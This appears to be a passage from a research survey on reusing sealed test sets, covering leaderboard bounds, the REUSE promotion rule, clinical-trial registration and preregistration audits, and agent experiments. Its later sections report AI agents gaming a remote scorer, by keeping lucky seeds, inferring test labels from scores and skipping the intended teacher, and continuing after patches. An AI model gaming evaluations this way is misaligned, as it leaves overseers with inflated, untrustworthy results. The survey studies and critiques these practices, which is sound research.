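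Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder without a step size. It announces a new record when the improvement exceeds one standard error of the item-by-item difference from the previous best. They describe this test as mainly heuristic. In simulations with 4,000 hidden labels, their attack badly biased a leaderboard that worked like the one on Kaggle, a competition website, but biased the Ladder only slightly. They also replayed 1,785 real entries from a Kaggle contest on judging photographs, and the rankings barely changed. Because that contest had seen little overfitting, the replay shows that the Ladder does no harm to an honest competition, but the evidence that it protects against attacks comes from the simulations.

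Two later results qualify the guarantee. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) presents an attack that biases the original Ladder, and shows that adding noise resists the attack and improves the error rate from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4). Hardt also explains that a better rate would be difficult to achieve because it would improve on the best known results for answering adaptive questions in general. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can stay accurate for many more than n² such questions. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when a participant has several accounts, the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Five agents that share what they learn are in the same position as one participant with five accounts, so the custodian should keep a single record for all of them.

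Bertran and colleagues reduce the Ladder's answer to one bit, "improved" or "not improved", which makes the margins much more usable. With 50 entries, at most 7 improvements and 5,000 items, the margin is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. Counting all possible strings of 50 answers would give a margin of 6.2 points. The margins are smaller because improvements are rare, so far fewer strings are possible.

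### REUSE: decisions only, with a divided error budget

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same counting to AI systems that improve themselves. Its procedure, REUSE, decides after each round of proposals whether to replace the current system. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every replacement over the whole run is a true improvement.

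In each round an agent proposes K candidates. REUSE runs each candidate and the current system on the same fixed set of tasks and ignores the tasks on which both succeed or both fail. A candidate that is no better than the current system should win at most half of the remaining tasks on average. REUSE therefore computes the chance that flipping a fair coin once per remaining task would give at least as many heads as the candidate has wins. The candidate passes if this chance is small enough, and REUSE promotes the passing candidate with the largest measured gain. The agent learns which candidate was promoted, if any, but never sees a score.

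"Small enough" depends on how many histories could have led to this comparison. In round t, after p promotions, each comparison may use up an error probability of

δ = α·w·v / (C(t−1, p)·K^(p+1))

C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose which of the earlier rounds ended in a promotion, and K^p is the number of ways to choose the winners. The extra factor of K accounts for the candidates in the current round. The weights w = 1/(t(t+1)) and v = 1/((p+1)(p+2)) divide α among rounds and numbers of promotions. Each set of weights sums to 1, so the total over all possible histories never exceeds α. In the experiments, half of δ goes to the promotion test and half to a running lower bound on the total improvement, which REUSE makes available to auditors but not to the agent.

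The required winning margin rises quickly. With α = 5%, one candidate per round and 100 tasks on which the two systems differ, the candidate must win 63 of those tasks in the first round. In round 100, after three promotions, it must win 85. If the full test set has 2,000 tasks, the measured gain needed rises from 1.3 to 3.5 percentage points.

Sun and colleagues prove that some increase of this kind is unavoidable for a broad class of promotion rules. If the threshold grows too slowly, an agent that sees only the promotion decisions can get a candidate promoted that is no better than the current system. The agent adds a useless random feature to each proposal, records which proposals are promoted, and combines the features from those proposals into one candidate that happens to suit the fixed tasks.

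They tested REUSE on a standard dataset of forest types. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to a classification program in each of 200 rounds. They repeated this with 30 random seeds for each of two evaluation set sizes, and estimated the true gains on 50,000 separate examples. The table shows four of their eight rules, with total false promotions over the 30 runs.

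| Promotion rule | False promotions, 2,000 items | True gain, in points | False promotions, 10,000 items | True gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best of the candidates | 75 | 7.04 | 71 | 7.19 |
| Test each candidate at 5% | 4 | 6.45 | 3 | 7.23 |
| Divide 5% equally among all 1,600 comparisons | 0 | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 |

The naive rule made 75 false promotions, about a fifth of its total, but still finished with a system as good as REUSE's. Its errors were evidently small, and later improvements made up for them. However, its record of progress was less accurate. With 2,000 items, its final score overstated its true gain by 0.43 points, compared with 0.05 for REUSE.

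The comparison with the equal division is weaker evidence for REUSE than it seems. Both rules avoided false promotions, so the experiment doesn't show that accounting for histories prevented any errors. With 2,000 items, REUSE achieved a much larger gain than the equal division, but it was also the only rule that first screened candidates on development data and submitted those that looked promising. Some or all of its advantage may come from this screening, which the equal division could have used too. Zero failures in 30 runs is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true failure rate of up to about 10% of runs, so the support for REUSE's guarantee comes from the proof rather than these runs.

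### Looking repeatedly at one method

Alpha spending, a well-known technique for repeated looks at data in clinical trials, solves a different problem from reusing a sealed test set. In a trial, the treatment stays the same and new patients keep arriving. The trial's monitors want to look at the results several times so that they can stop early if the treatment clearly works or clearly harms patients. If they apply an ordinary 5% test at each of five evenly spaced looks, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%.

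Lan and DeMets introduced the spending approach in 1983. The trial's statisticians choose a function A(s) in advance, where s is the fraction of the data collected so far. It rises from 0 at the start to α at the end. At look i they set the threshold so that, if the treatment has no effect,

P(first crossing happens at look i) = A(sᵢ) − A(sᵢ₋₁)

The terms add up to α however many looks there are. The thresholds are less strict than a union bound would give, because each look reuses the data from earlier looks. The test statistics at fractions s₁ < s₂ have correlation sqrt(s₁/s₂), which lets statisticians compute the exact probability of a first crossing.

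The spending function determines how easily a trial can stop early. With A(s) = αs and α = 5%, a look at the halfway point spends 2.5%. A popular alternative, modelled on a design by O'Brien and Fleming, spends only about 0.6% at that point, so the final threshold is almost the same as it would be without the early look.

If scoring is expensive, a custodian could score the frozen deception method on 500 items, stop if the result is already clear, and otherwise score the other 500. The thresholds are valid only while the method stays frozen. If the laboratory changes the method after the first look, the first 500 items have influenced the new version, and only the other 500 are fresh. The correlation formula also no longer applies to the two scores, because they belong to different methods. Reusing a fixed test set while the method changes requires a count of possible histories, as in REUSE.

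### When more than one use is defensible

Strict single use is the right rule when the exact score will be revealed after the first attempt. The model plan commits the laboratory to publishing every result item by item, pass or fail, and this alone rules out a second attempt on the same items. Single use is also the right rule when the expected gain is only slightly above what the method needs to pass, because the wider margin required for repeated use would turn many true successes into failures. Researchers should not assume a budget of uses for a public benchmark, because no one can count its users.

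Allowing a few attempts is defensible if the plan fixes their number and the custodian replies only "pass" or "fail", stops at the first pass and withholds all scores until the attempts are over. Three attempts on these terms widen the margin from 4.3 points to 4.9. In the model plan, the laboratory would divide its 5% chance of error by three, which would raise the gain it has to measure by a point or a little more. Two more attempts may well be worth that increase, since agents can often repair a method in a day. The laboratory would still publish everything, but only after the last attempt.

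A laboratory with five finished methods can do better still if the custodian scores them all at once and releases the exact scores, each with a margin of 5.1 points, including the winner's. This counts as five methods fixed in advance, provided nobody submits a sixth.

If the laboratory wants exact scores between attempts, it should split the items into batches and use a new batch for each attempt. Three batches of 333 give a margin of 8.5 points each, slightly better than the 9.4 from scoring all 1,000 items three times. For 20 attempts, both approaches give a margin of 26 points. Reusing the full set with exact scores therefore guarantees no more accuracy than splitting it, and splitting is easier to enforce.

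In theory, allowing up to 20 pass-or-fail attempts, stopping at the first pass, adds only 1.5 points to the bound for a single use. We would still allow only a handful, because each attempt could leak information in ways the bound doesn't cover.

### Leaks that no bound covers

The count of possible methods is valid only if the list of possible answers is complete. If the custodian replies "fail, but it was close", there are at least three possible answers, and the margin calculated for pass or fail no longer applies. Error messages, running times and crash reports also count as answers if they depend on the test items.

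Publication is harder to control. If a paper reports that one family of methods failed on a sealed set and another nearly passed, agents in other laboratories can build on those results. Each laboratory might then use the set once and describe its use as the first, even though another laboratory's results influenced its choice of method. The M in the formula has to cover the uses by all these laboratories.

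A model may also have seen the test items before the search began. REUSE's guarantee assumes that the evaluation set is independent of the agent, its development data and the starting system. If a language model was trained on the items, that assumption fails before the first use, and even a single score can be badly inflated. The model can also be influenced indirectly. For example, the forest dataset in the REUSE experiment has been public since 1998, so Qwen may have read which settings work well on it, and people may have found those settings using some of the rows in the evaluation set. The effect is probably tiny in that experiment, but the theorem provides no way to measure it.

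The formulas also don't test whether the items are independent or representative of real use. In the earlier example of 1,000 items made from 100 scenarios, n could be as low as 100, which would widen the margin for a single use from 4.3 points to 13.6.

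## Records from clinical trials and registered reports

The bounds above assume that people follow the rules, but we need evidence from practice to know how often they do. Medicine has the longest record of such evidence. Drug companies have a lot of money at stake in their trials, and regulators have spent decades making it harder to adjust a trial after seeing its results. Psychologists adopted similar rules much later but have studied the effects more closely.

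### How a drug trial fixes its analysis

A company runs a pivotal trial to show a regulator that a drug works. The company registers the trial in a public database such as ClinicalTrials.gov, ideally before the first patient joins. The entry lists the primary outcome, the planned number of patients and the expected end date, so outsiders can see that the trial exists even if nobody publishes the result. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Leading medical journals began refusing unregistered trials in 2005, and a 2007 US law required registration of most drug trials beyond the earliest phase.

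ICH's *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), usually called E9, contains the standard rules for analyzing a clinical trial. Regulators and drug companies wrote this guideline for use in the European Union, Japan and the United States. Under E9, statisticians describe the main features of the analysis in the trial's protocol. They may leave the details to a separate statistical analysis plan, which they can finish much later, but before anyone breaks the blind (reveals which patients got the drug and which got the placebo). They record when they finished the plan and when the blind was broken.

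Statisticians can safely edit the plan even when the data are nearly complete, because they don't yet know which group each patient was in and so can't tell which choices would favour the drug. E9 provides for a "blind review" after the last patient's final visit, in which staff check the pooled data for errors, outliers and missing values and settle how to handle them. The company then locks the database so that nobody can change an entry without leaving a record. A statistician receives the list of treatment assignments only after the lock, and then runs the planned analysis. Any analysis not planned in the protocol or its amendments counts as exploratory.

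When a trial uses alpha spending to allow interim analyses, an independent data monitoring committee reviews the results and can recommend stopping the trial. The people who run the trial don't see the interim results.

### One pivotal trial or two

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) long expected two successful pivotal trials before approving a drug. The statistical reason is that a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial at the usual threshold, but only a 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.0625% chance of passing two. Prasad and Makary (2026) give these chances as 250 in 10,000 and 6 in 10,000 in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*.

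Since 1997, Congress has explicitly allowed the FDA to approve a drug on one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", and most cancer drug approvals already rest on a single trial. In February 2026 Makary, who led the FDA, and Prasad, who led its centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced that one trial would become the default for all drugs. They argued that researchers now understand drug mechanisms well enough to need less statistical proof, and that each pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million. Both have since left the agency.

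The FDA's current position is less definite than the one in their article. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a revised draft guidance from June, treats both one trial plus confirmatory evidence and two trials as normal routes to approval, and lets reviewers ask for a second trial when the first has gaps. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026), a legal analysis, concludes that the draft does not set a one-trial default, although the FDA's parent department has described one good trial as generally sufficient "in many cases". In July the acting commissioner wrote that another article by Prasad and Makary had not communicated FDA policy, and referred readers to the agency's guidance database for it. The draft is not binding, and the FDA still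 decides case by case.

The draft also explains when one trial is too few. The chance that a drug that passes its trial is useless depends on how plausible the drug was beforehand. If 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs work and a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time, one trial each would pass 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones, so a fifth of the successes would be false. Two trials each would pass 81 working drugs and, on average, fewer than one useless drug. If half of the candidates worked, only about 3% of successes would be false after one trial. The FDA therefore says that it may expect a stricter threshold from a single trial when the earlier evidence is weak.

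A stricter threshold on one trial can protect against luck as well as two trials can, but not against a flaw in the design. The FDA notes that two identical trials share their flaws too, and that success in two differently designed trials is more persuasive. Likewise, the developers of the deception method could guard against luck by requiring a larger margin on one sealed set. But if the custodian's items all reward some superficial habit, only a set that other people wrote in another format is likely to expose this.

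### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded since 1970. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later.

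Chance is a poor explanation for a difference this large. Kaplan and Irvin also found that the share of trials using a placebo had not changed, and that industry co-sponsorship did not predict the result. They suggest that registration is a likely cause, because it stops researchers from choosing a primary outcome after seeing which one came out well. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome, which supports this explanation. If researchers had been free to choose those measures as primary outcomes after seeing the results, the later success rate could have been close to the earlier one.

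The comparison still can't show that registration caused the fall, because other things changed over the same period. By 2000 far more heart patients were taking statins and other effective drugs, which left less for a new treatment to improve. Researchers may also have found the easy successes first. Large heart trials take years, so some that reported soon after 2000 had begun before the registry opened, and registration could hardly have influenced their choice of primary outcome. Separating these explanations would require comparing registered and unregistered trials from the same years.

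Comparing two records of the same trials avoids confounding by changes over time. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials with the journal literature. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that conveyed a positive result. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, whereas the FDA had judged 51% of all 74 positive.

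This is stronger evidence than the heart trials provide, but it supports a narrower claim, that a complete list of trials held by someone other than the company reveals failures that the published literature leaves out. It doesn't show that researchers behave differently when they know the list exists. For agent-found methods, the custodian could keep and publish a list of every evaluation that starts.

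### Standard papers and registered reports

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with all 71 registered reports they could find in the field. Of the ordinary papers, 96% reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% is hard to believe as a description of the research that psychologists carried out. If a share π of tested hypotheses is true, and studies detect a true effect with probability w and wrongly report a false one with probability α, the expected share of positive results is

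positive share = π·w + (1 − π)·α

Even if every hypothesis were true (π = 1), a positive share of 96% would require studies to detect real effects 96% of the time, and most psychology studies have been too small for that. The registered reports' positive share of 44% does not require power that high or every hypothesis to be true. With w = 90% and α = 5%, it means that about 46% of the hypotheses were true.

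We can therefore be fairly confident that something filters the ordinary literature. We are much less sure how much of the gap comes from the registered format. More than half of the registered reports were replications, often of findings that people already doubted. Leaving these out raises the positive share only to 50%, so replications explain little of the gap. But researchers also choose the format themselves, and they may choose it for risky questions because the journal promises to publish whatever they find. Ordinary papers on the same questions might also have had fewer positive results.

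Registered reports also change several things at once. Reviewers can improve the design, the plan limits the analysis, and the promise of publication keeps failures from going unpublished. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of the plan. It compared 193 preregistered psychology studies, selected because they had earned a badge or a prize for preregistering, with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies did not have a lower share of positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors. They did have larger samples, and their researchers more often calculated beforehand how many participants they needed.

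This result suggests that depositing a plan is not enough, but it is not conclusive, since larger samples detect more real effects and could have offset a drop in false ones. Still, if the plan itself accounted for most of the gap between 96% and 44%, we would expect to see some effect here. We guess that review and the promise to publish explain much of the gap. A laboratory that preregisters but can still leave a failed evaluation unpublished may then get little of the benefit.

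Registered reports also seem to be better papers. In *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports compared with the standard publishing model* (Soderberg, Errington and colleagues, 2021), 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers, some by the same authors and some from the same journals. On a scale from −4 to +4, with positive numbers favouring the registered report, the average differences were 0.99 for the rigour of the methods, 0.66 for overall quality and 0.13 for novelty. The novelty result is reassuring because critics had worried that the format would produce dull work. However, the format is hard to hide from experienced readers, and those who like it may rate it generously. Careful researchers may also be more likely to choose registered reports.

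None of these studies assigned researchers to a format at random, so we can't tell from them how much the same researchers would have changed their behaviour under a different format. There is good evidence that standard publication hides many failures, but the claim that preregistration alone fixes this is much less well supported.

### How often people depart from their plans

To check whether medical journals enforce registered plans, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, compared the reported outcomes of every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks with the outcomes specified before the trial. Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies serious enough for the team to write to the journal. On average, a paper correctly reported 76% of its planned primary outcomes and 55% of its planned secondary ones, and included 5.4 new outcomes that were not labelled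 as new.

The journals did little about undisclosed switching. They published 23 of the 58 letters, after a median delay of 99 days, and their policies varied, with some publishing every letter and others none. All of these journals had endorsed reporting rules that forbid such switching, and any reviewer could have looked up the registrations, but evidently nobody had the job of comparing the paper with the plan.

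Preregistered psychology papers also often deviate from their plans. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined all 27 studies that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between early 2015 and late 2017. Two followed their plans completely. Of the 25 that deviated, one disclosed every deviation and nine disclosed none. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* (van den Akker and colleagues, 2023) compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting papers. About half of the studies left out at least one planned hypothesis, and more than half added an unplanned one.

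Researchers can depart from a plan without cheating, and the audits don't establish how much these changes biased the results. Many early plans were vague or impractical, and some of the changes probably improved the studies. If researchers had added hypotheses to look successful, we would expect those hypotheses to be statistically significant more often than the planned ones, but in the larger audit they were not clearly more likely to be. The audits do establish that readers can't take a preregistration badge as evidence that a paper reports what its authors planned.

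Experts in research reform can also make inaccurate claims about preregistration. Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2023), in *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, reported that findings replicated well when laboratories used rigorous practices, including preregistration. The journal retracted the paper in 2024, partly because the authors had not preregistered the analyses behind the headline claim, although the paper said they had.

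Agents and software make this kind of checking much easier. The custodian can run a registered script and publish its raw output, and anyone can compare that output with the paper. For this to work, the registration needs to specify one primary outcome and define it with a formula instead of a description. A program could also flag planned outcomes that are missing from the paper, a task that took the COMPare team weeks of reading.

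### Preregistration in machine learning before agents

Machine learning researchers tried registered reports at two NeurIPS workshops, in 2020 and 2021, before AI agents were running searches. Volunteers wrote all the papers and there was no comparison group, so the workshops are evidence that the format is feasible in the field, but not that it makes results more accurate.

Hofman and colleagues split registration into two stages so that researchers building predictors wouldn't have to choose a kind of model before training. Such a requirement would be a pointless restriction, because these researchers don't care in advance which kind performs best. In psychology, by contrast, researchers usually know which statistical model they will fit.

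*Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post by one of Hofman's co-authors, gives more detail on the trial with six doctoral students. The students had to predict depression in teenagers from a national survey. Several had to be reminded to name a specific metric or to say how they would transform the data, because they were used to deciding this as they went along. Five of the six saw some value in preregistration but disagreed about what it was for. The post's author warns against treating registration as a mark of good science.

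Besides giving methods unequal computing time, researchers can make a comparison unfair by tuning their own method harder than its competitors or by picking weak competitors. According to the post, they tend to do this, usually without meaning to. An agent search could make 150 attempts at the new method and only one at the baseline. A laboratory that wants credit for the idea should let a second group of agents use the same budget to improve the baseline.

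Gundersen answers several reasons AI researchers might think they don't need registered reports. One is that most AI research is theoretical, to which he replies that 81% of papers at top AI conferences report experiments. Another is that the field is already rigorous because the large conferences have reproducibility checklists. He responds by citing teams that could not reproduce many recent results on recommender systems, and several supposed improvements on a well-known image generator that turned out not to be improvements. These are good replies because they show the problem occurring in AI itself.

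Some people object that psychologists invented registered reports for problems that computer experiments don't have, since computers are deterministic. Gundersen replies that AI research also involves people and society, but this is a weaker argument, since it applies to only some AI research. A more direct answer is that picking the best of many scores causes the same bias even when every run is exactly repeatable.

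Registered reports are hard to fit into AI conferences because most leading conferences meet once a year and review each paper once, whereas a registered report needs one review of the plan and another of the results. Gundersen considers using successive review rounds, but a team whose experiments ran late would then have an accepted plan and no results. He thinks journals suit the format better, despite the delay from the extra review.

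One objection to preregistration that applies directly to agent searches is that plans don't suit exploratory work. A student in Hofman's study realised that he could not have preregistered his earlier research on the behaviour of language models, because he hadn't known what he was looking for. This is a fair objection to registering a whole project, but a weak one to registering a final evaluation, since agents can explore freely until the freeze.

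Another student objected that researchers could lie by training and testing a model first and registering it afterwards, and the blog post concedes that preregistration is still an honour system. The usual reply is that fraud is rare and that the plan mainly helps honest people avoid fooling themselves. That is reasonable for a doctoral student with one project, but less reassuring for a company with a product to sell or an agent that has learned to raise its score by any means available.

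### What carries over to agent-found methods

A laboratory can copy most of the paperwork of a clinical trial directly, and some of it, such as blind review, works better with software. Once the deception method and its baseline have produced answers to the sealed items, the custodian could mix the answers together, remove the labels and check for empty replies or broken formatting before computing any score. If the custodian finds a bug at this stage, the team can decide how to handle it without knowing which method the decision helps. This would be fairer than the usual practice of looking for bugs after a disappointing result. Blinding works only if the two sets of answers look alike, and a method that makes a model unusually blunt would be easy to recognize. The custodian should also hide the labels from the judge, since judging doesn't require them.

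Comparisons between methods can be more precise than comparisons between treatments in medicine. In most trials, each patient receives either the drug or the placebo, so chance differences between the two groups add error to the comparison. The deception method and its baseline can both answer all 1,000 items, which removes that source of error. Outsiders can also rerun a frozen method to check the reported score, whereas patients who have already taken a drug cannot repeat the trial under the same conditions.

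A monitoring committee has less to do here than in a clinical trial. Running a bad method on another 500 questions harms no patients, so stopping early saves only computing time. But just as the company in a clinical trial does not see interim results, the laboratory should see no scores until the custodian has finished.

A second drug trial needs new patients, so it produces fresh evidence, and regulators welcome it. The equivalent for a method discovered by AI agents is a test on a second sealed set, because rerunning the method on the same sealed items produces almost no fresh evidence and gives the laboratory another chance to get lucky.

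The comparison with medicine fails most clearly on secrecy. A pivotal trial involves hundreds of patients, their doctors, ethics committees and pharmacies, so a company can hide a trial's result but can hardly hide that the trial took place. A laboratory with a copy of the sealed items could run its method on them overnight without anyone else knowing. Suppose a method has a 20% chance of passing in any one run because its true gain is slightly too small. With five secret runs from different random seeds, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%. The laboratory could then register the winning seed, freeze the model and pass an official evaluation that looked proper. Neither a public registry nor a hash would reveal the earlier runs, so the laboratory must not have the items at all.

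## Experiments in which agents could query the scorer repeatedly

An agent that repeatedly receives scores on a dataset can learn from that dataset without having direct access to it. In the worst case, reusing a dataset this way makes the scores almost worthless. But machine learning researchers have reused the same test sets for years with much less harm than that. Several recent studies have examined whether this is still true when AI agents do the research.

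### Reused test sets before agents

In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled images, by repeating the steps that had produced the originals. According to a summary by Bertran and colleagues, models scored noticeably lower on the new images, but those that had done better on the old images mostly did better on the new ones too. If the better models had gained their lead by tuning to the old images, that lead should have disappeared on the new ones. The drop therefore seems to come mostly from differences between the old and new images.

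In the same year, Roelofs and colleagues also found little evidence of substantial overfitting when they compared the public and private leaderboards of over one hundred Kaggle competitions. Competitors see the public leaderboard during a contest, but the private one, which is based on different data, stays hidden until the end (*Kaggle Chronicles*, 2025). In the photo contest that Blum and Hardt replayed, the 50 leading entries even did slightly worse on the 3,600 public photographs than on the 8,400 private ones, apparently because the public set happened to contain more hard cases.

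*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a particle physics contest with almost 2,000 participants, in which the team at the top of the public leaderboard finished eighth on the private one. The team said it had been adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, which is close to what an agent search does. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) warns that some competitors may overfit on purpose, to discourage rivals or to recover the hidden answers. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on 75 Kaggle contests, ranks them against the private leaderboards because submissions sometimes overfit the public ones.

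Kaggle competitors also have a good reason not to overfit to the public leaderboard, since only the private ranking decides who wins. An agent instructed to raise the visible score lacks this incentive.

### Strategies that fit in 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues propose that reusing a validation set does little harm because successful machine learning strategies can be described briefly. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores, but the final strategy is often a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimiser and a batch size. The number of such short lists is limited, so it is unlikely that one of them fits the quirks of a particular validation set by chance.

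Agents make this idea testable because, unlike people, they can start over with no memory of earlier work. In each experiment, an "explorer" agent based on Claude Opus changed a training script for up to several hundred rounds and read its score on a validation set after each one. Another agent then compressed the winning strategy into a prompt of at most 64 or 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A fresh "reproducer" agent built a model from only the prompt and the training data, without seeing the explorer's code or any validation scores. The prompts are hard for a person to read. One begins "12L 768", which means a network with 12 layers, each 768 units wide.

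The eight datasets covered census records, simulated gene data, film reviews, image recognition, image generation, language modelling and predictions of which chatbot answer people prefer. On all eight, the explorers' scores on validation data stayed close to their scores on untouched holdout data. The explorers set 41 records, and reproducers with 32-token prompts came within 5% of the explorer's score, or beat it, for 38 of them. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

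An allowance of 5% is too generous for some of these tasks. On the film reviews, reproducers with an empty prompt reached about 91% accuracy, while the best explorers finished at about 94%. The relative difference is only 3.5%, so an agent given no information would have passed. The same is true of the census data. These two datasets account for eight of the 38 successes, and those eight provide very little evidence.

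The simulated gene data provide the cleanest evidence because Bertran and colleagues generated them, so Claude's background knowledge could not have included which methods work well on them. The explorer's accuracy rose from 57% to about 75%, far more than the allowance, and the reproducers passed at all four records. For public datasets such as CIFAR-10, Claude's background knowledge includes years of published results, so a short prompt can refer to choices that other people had already tuned to the test data.

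In a second set of experiments, explorers received only one-bit answers ("improved" or "not improved"). They did as well as explorers that received exact scores, or slightly better, on all eight datasets. One-bit answers therefore seem to give tighter error bounds with little loss in performance, at least on tasks where good ideas produce large improvements.

The theory also predicts that overfitted results should not survive compression. To test this, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers the validation examples themselves and told them their sole objective was to maximise validation accuracy. On several tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels to it. The explorers trained on the validation data. For 38 of the 102 records, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. Reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to match the explorer in each of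 these 38 cases and in 6 of the other 64.

This confirms the prediction for a crude form of overfitting, training on the validation examples, which a reproducer without those examples cannot do however long its prompt is. The experiment is weaker evidence about agents that see only scores and pick lucky results, because a lucky random seed fits into a token or two and a reproducer could reuse it. Choosing among a limited number of seeds gains little on validation sets of 5,000 to 50,000 examples, but the gain could matter on a set of 200.

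The proof applies to the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. With 5,000 examples, the formal margin for a 32-token prompt is still around 20 points, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Most of the support for the description-length explanation is therefore empirical.

Of the three commitments, limiting the uses of the data is the one this study comes closest to meeting. The holdout sets were never in any agent's workspace, and the researchers computed holdout scores only after each run. For the one-bit experiments, they fixed the number of queries and improvements in advance, as the proof requires. They do not describe depositing a dated analysis plan, so readers cannot check when the researchers chose the 5% and 10% thresholds.

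### Weak-to-strong training with unlimited submissions

Agents behaved much less innocently when *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) let them query a scorer without limit. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. Alignment researchers study this problem because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

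The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (method − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a method that reaches 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 agent-hours that cost about $18,000. The agents had no access to the test labels, but they sent their predictions to a remote scorer, which returned the PGR.

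Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions turned their test set into a validation set. In the terms used here, it was a development set, and the study had no sealed set for this task. The 0.97 is therefore the score the search reached with unlimited submissions, and we can't say how much of it would remain on fresh questions about chatbot answers.

Some of the climb involved cheating. Agents tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation. Some used the scorer's output to work out the correct labels of individual test items. On the maths and coding tasks, agents got the right answers without using the weak teacher or anything the strong model had learned. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026),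 a summary of the study, says that the team detected and disqualified these entries. Disqualification removes only the cheating that the team noticed.

Tests on other tasks suggest that the best method was not just an artefact. The researchers applied it and another successful method from the chat task to maths and coding, where the job was to judge whether a solution was correct. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on maths but reduced performance on coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

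The methods were only partly frozen for those transfer tests. No one could add or remove components, but the researchers allowed new hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) for each dataset. If they chose these settings by scoring them on the same test items, 0.94 and 0.47 are each the best of several results, and outsiders can't tell how many. They could easily have avoided this by tuning on one part of the maths data and scoring the chosen settings once on the rest. The researchers also knew these datasets well, having set them aside for transfer tests because the agents kept finding shortcuts in them.

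The team then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but according to the full study, the team tested a different one, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. The null result is therefore weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97. The team also ran only one trial, and Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of extracting the production model's own judgements was too simple.

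The study met none of the three commitments for its headline number. Its methods could change after every score, it had no registered success criterion, and it did not limit how often the scorer could be used. Wen and colleagues sensibly conclude from this that agents' ideas should be tested on entirely separate datasets.

### Limits on the number of submissions

Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions helped against this behaviour only when the limit was extreme, at about ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work. At any limit they considered practical, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and returned to the same tricks. Wen and colleagues report this in two sentences without figures, so it is best treated as an experienced team's observation rather than a measured effect.

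A statistical bound limits how much a given number of answers can reveal, but an agent can choose the most useful questions to ask. In one hobby project, a programmer gave a Claude agent 20 submissions to a validation set and told it that its true goal was the score on a separate hidden test. The agent still used the last 13 to run variations of one algorithm with different random seeds. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that telling an agent about a final evaluation doesn't make it behave like a Kaggle competitor.

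With only ten submissions in hundreds of hours, agents also need another source of feedback, such as a development set they can query freely.

One-bit feedback is a promising alternative because it reduces what each answer reveals without reducing the number of experiments. However, Bertran and colleagues did not test it on agents that were trying to cheat. In their overfitting experiments, the agents could read the validation examples directly. One-bit answers would make labels harder to recover, but an agent could still rerun a model until it got the answer "improved" by chance.

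### Ten alignment failures and 1,601 methods

Chen and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the weak-to-strong study, closed several of these loopholes in experiments published in August 2026. Their agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, submitted trained models instead of predictions, so they could not change their answer to one test item and see how the score changed. They saw only overall scores. The operating system stopped them from reading the held-out data, and a monitor had to approve the code for each method before training.

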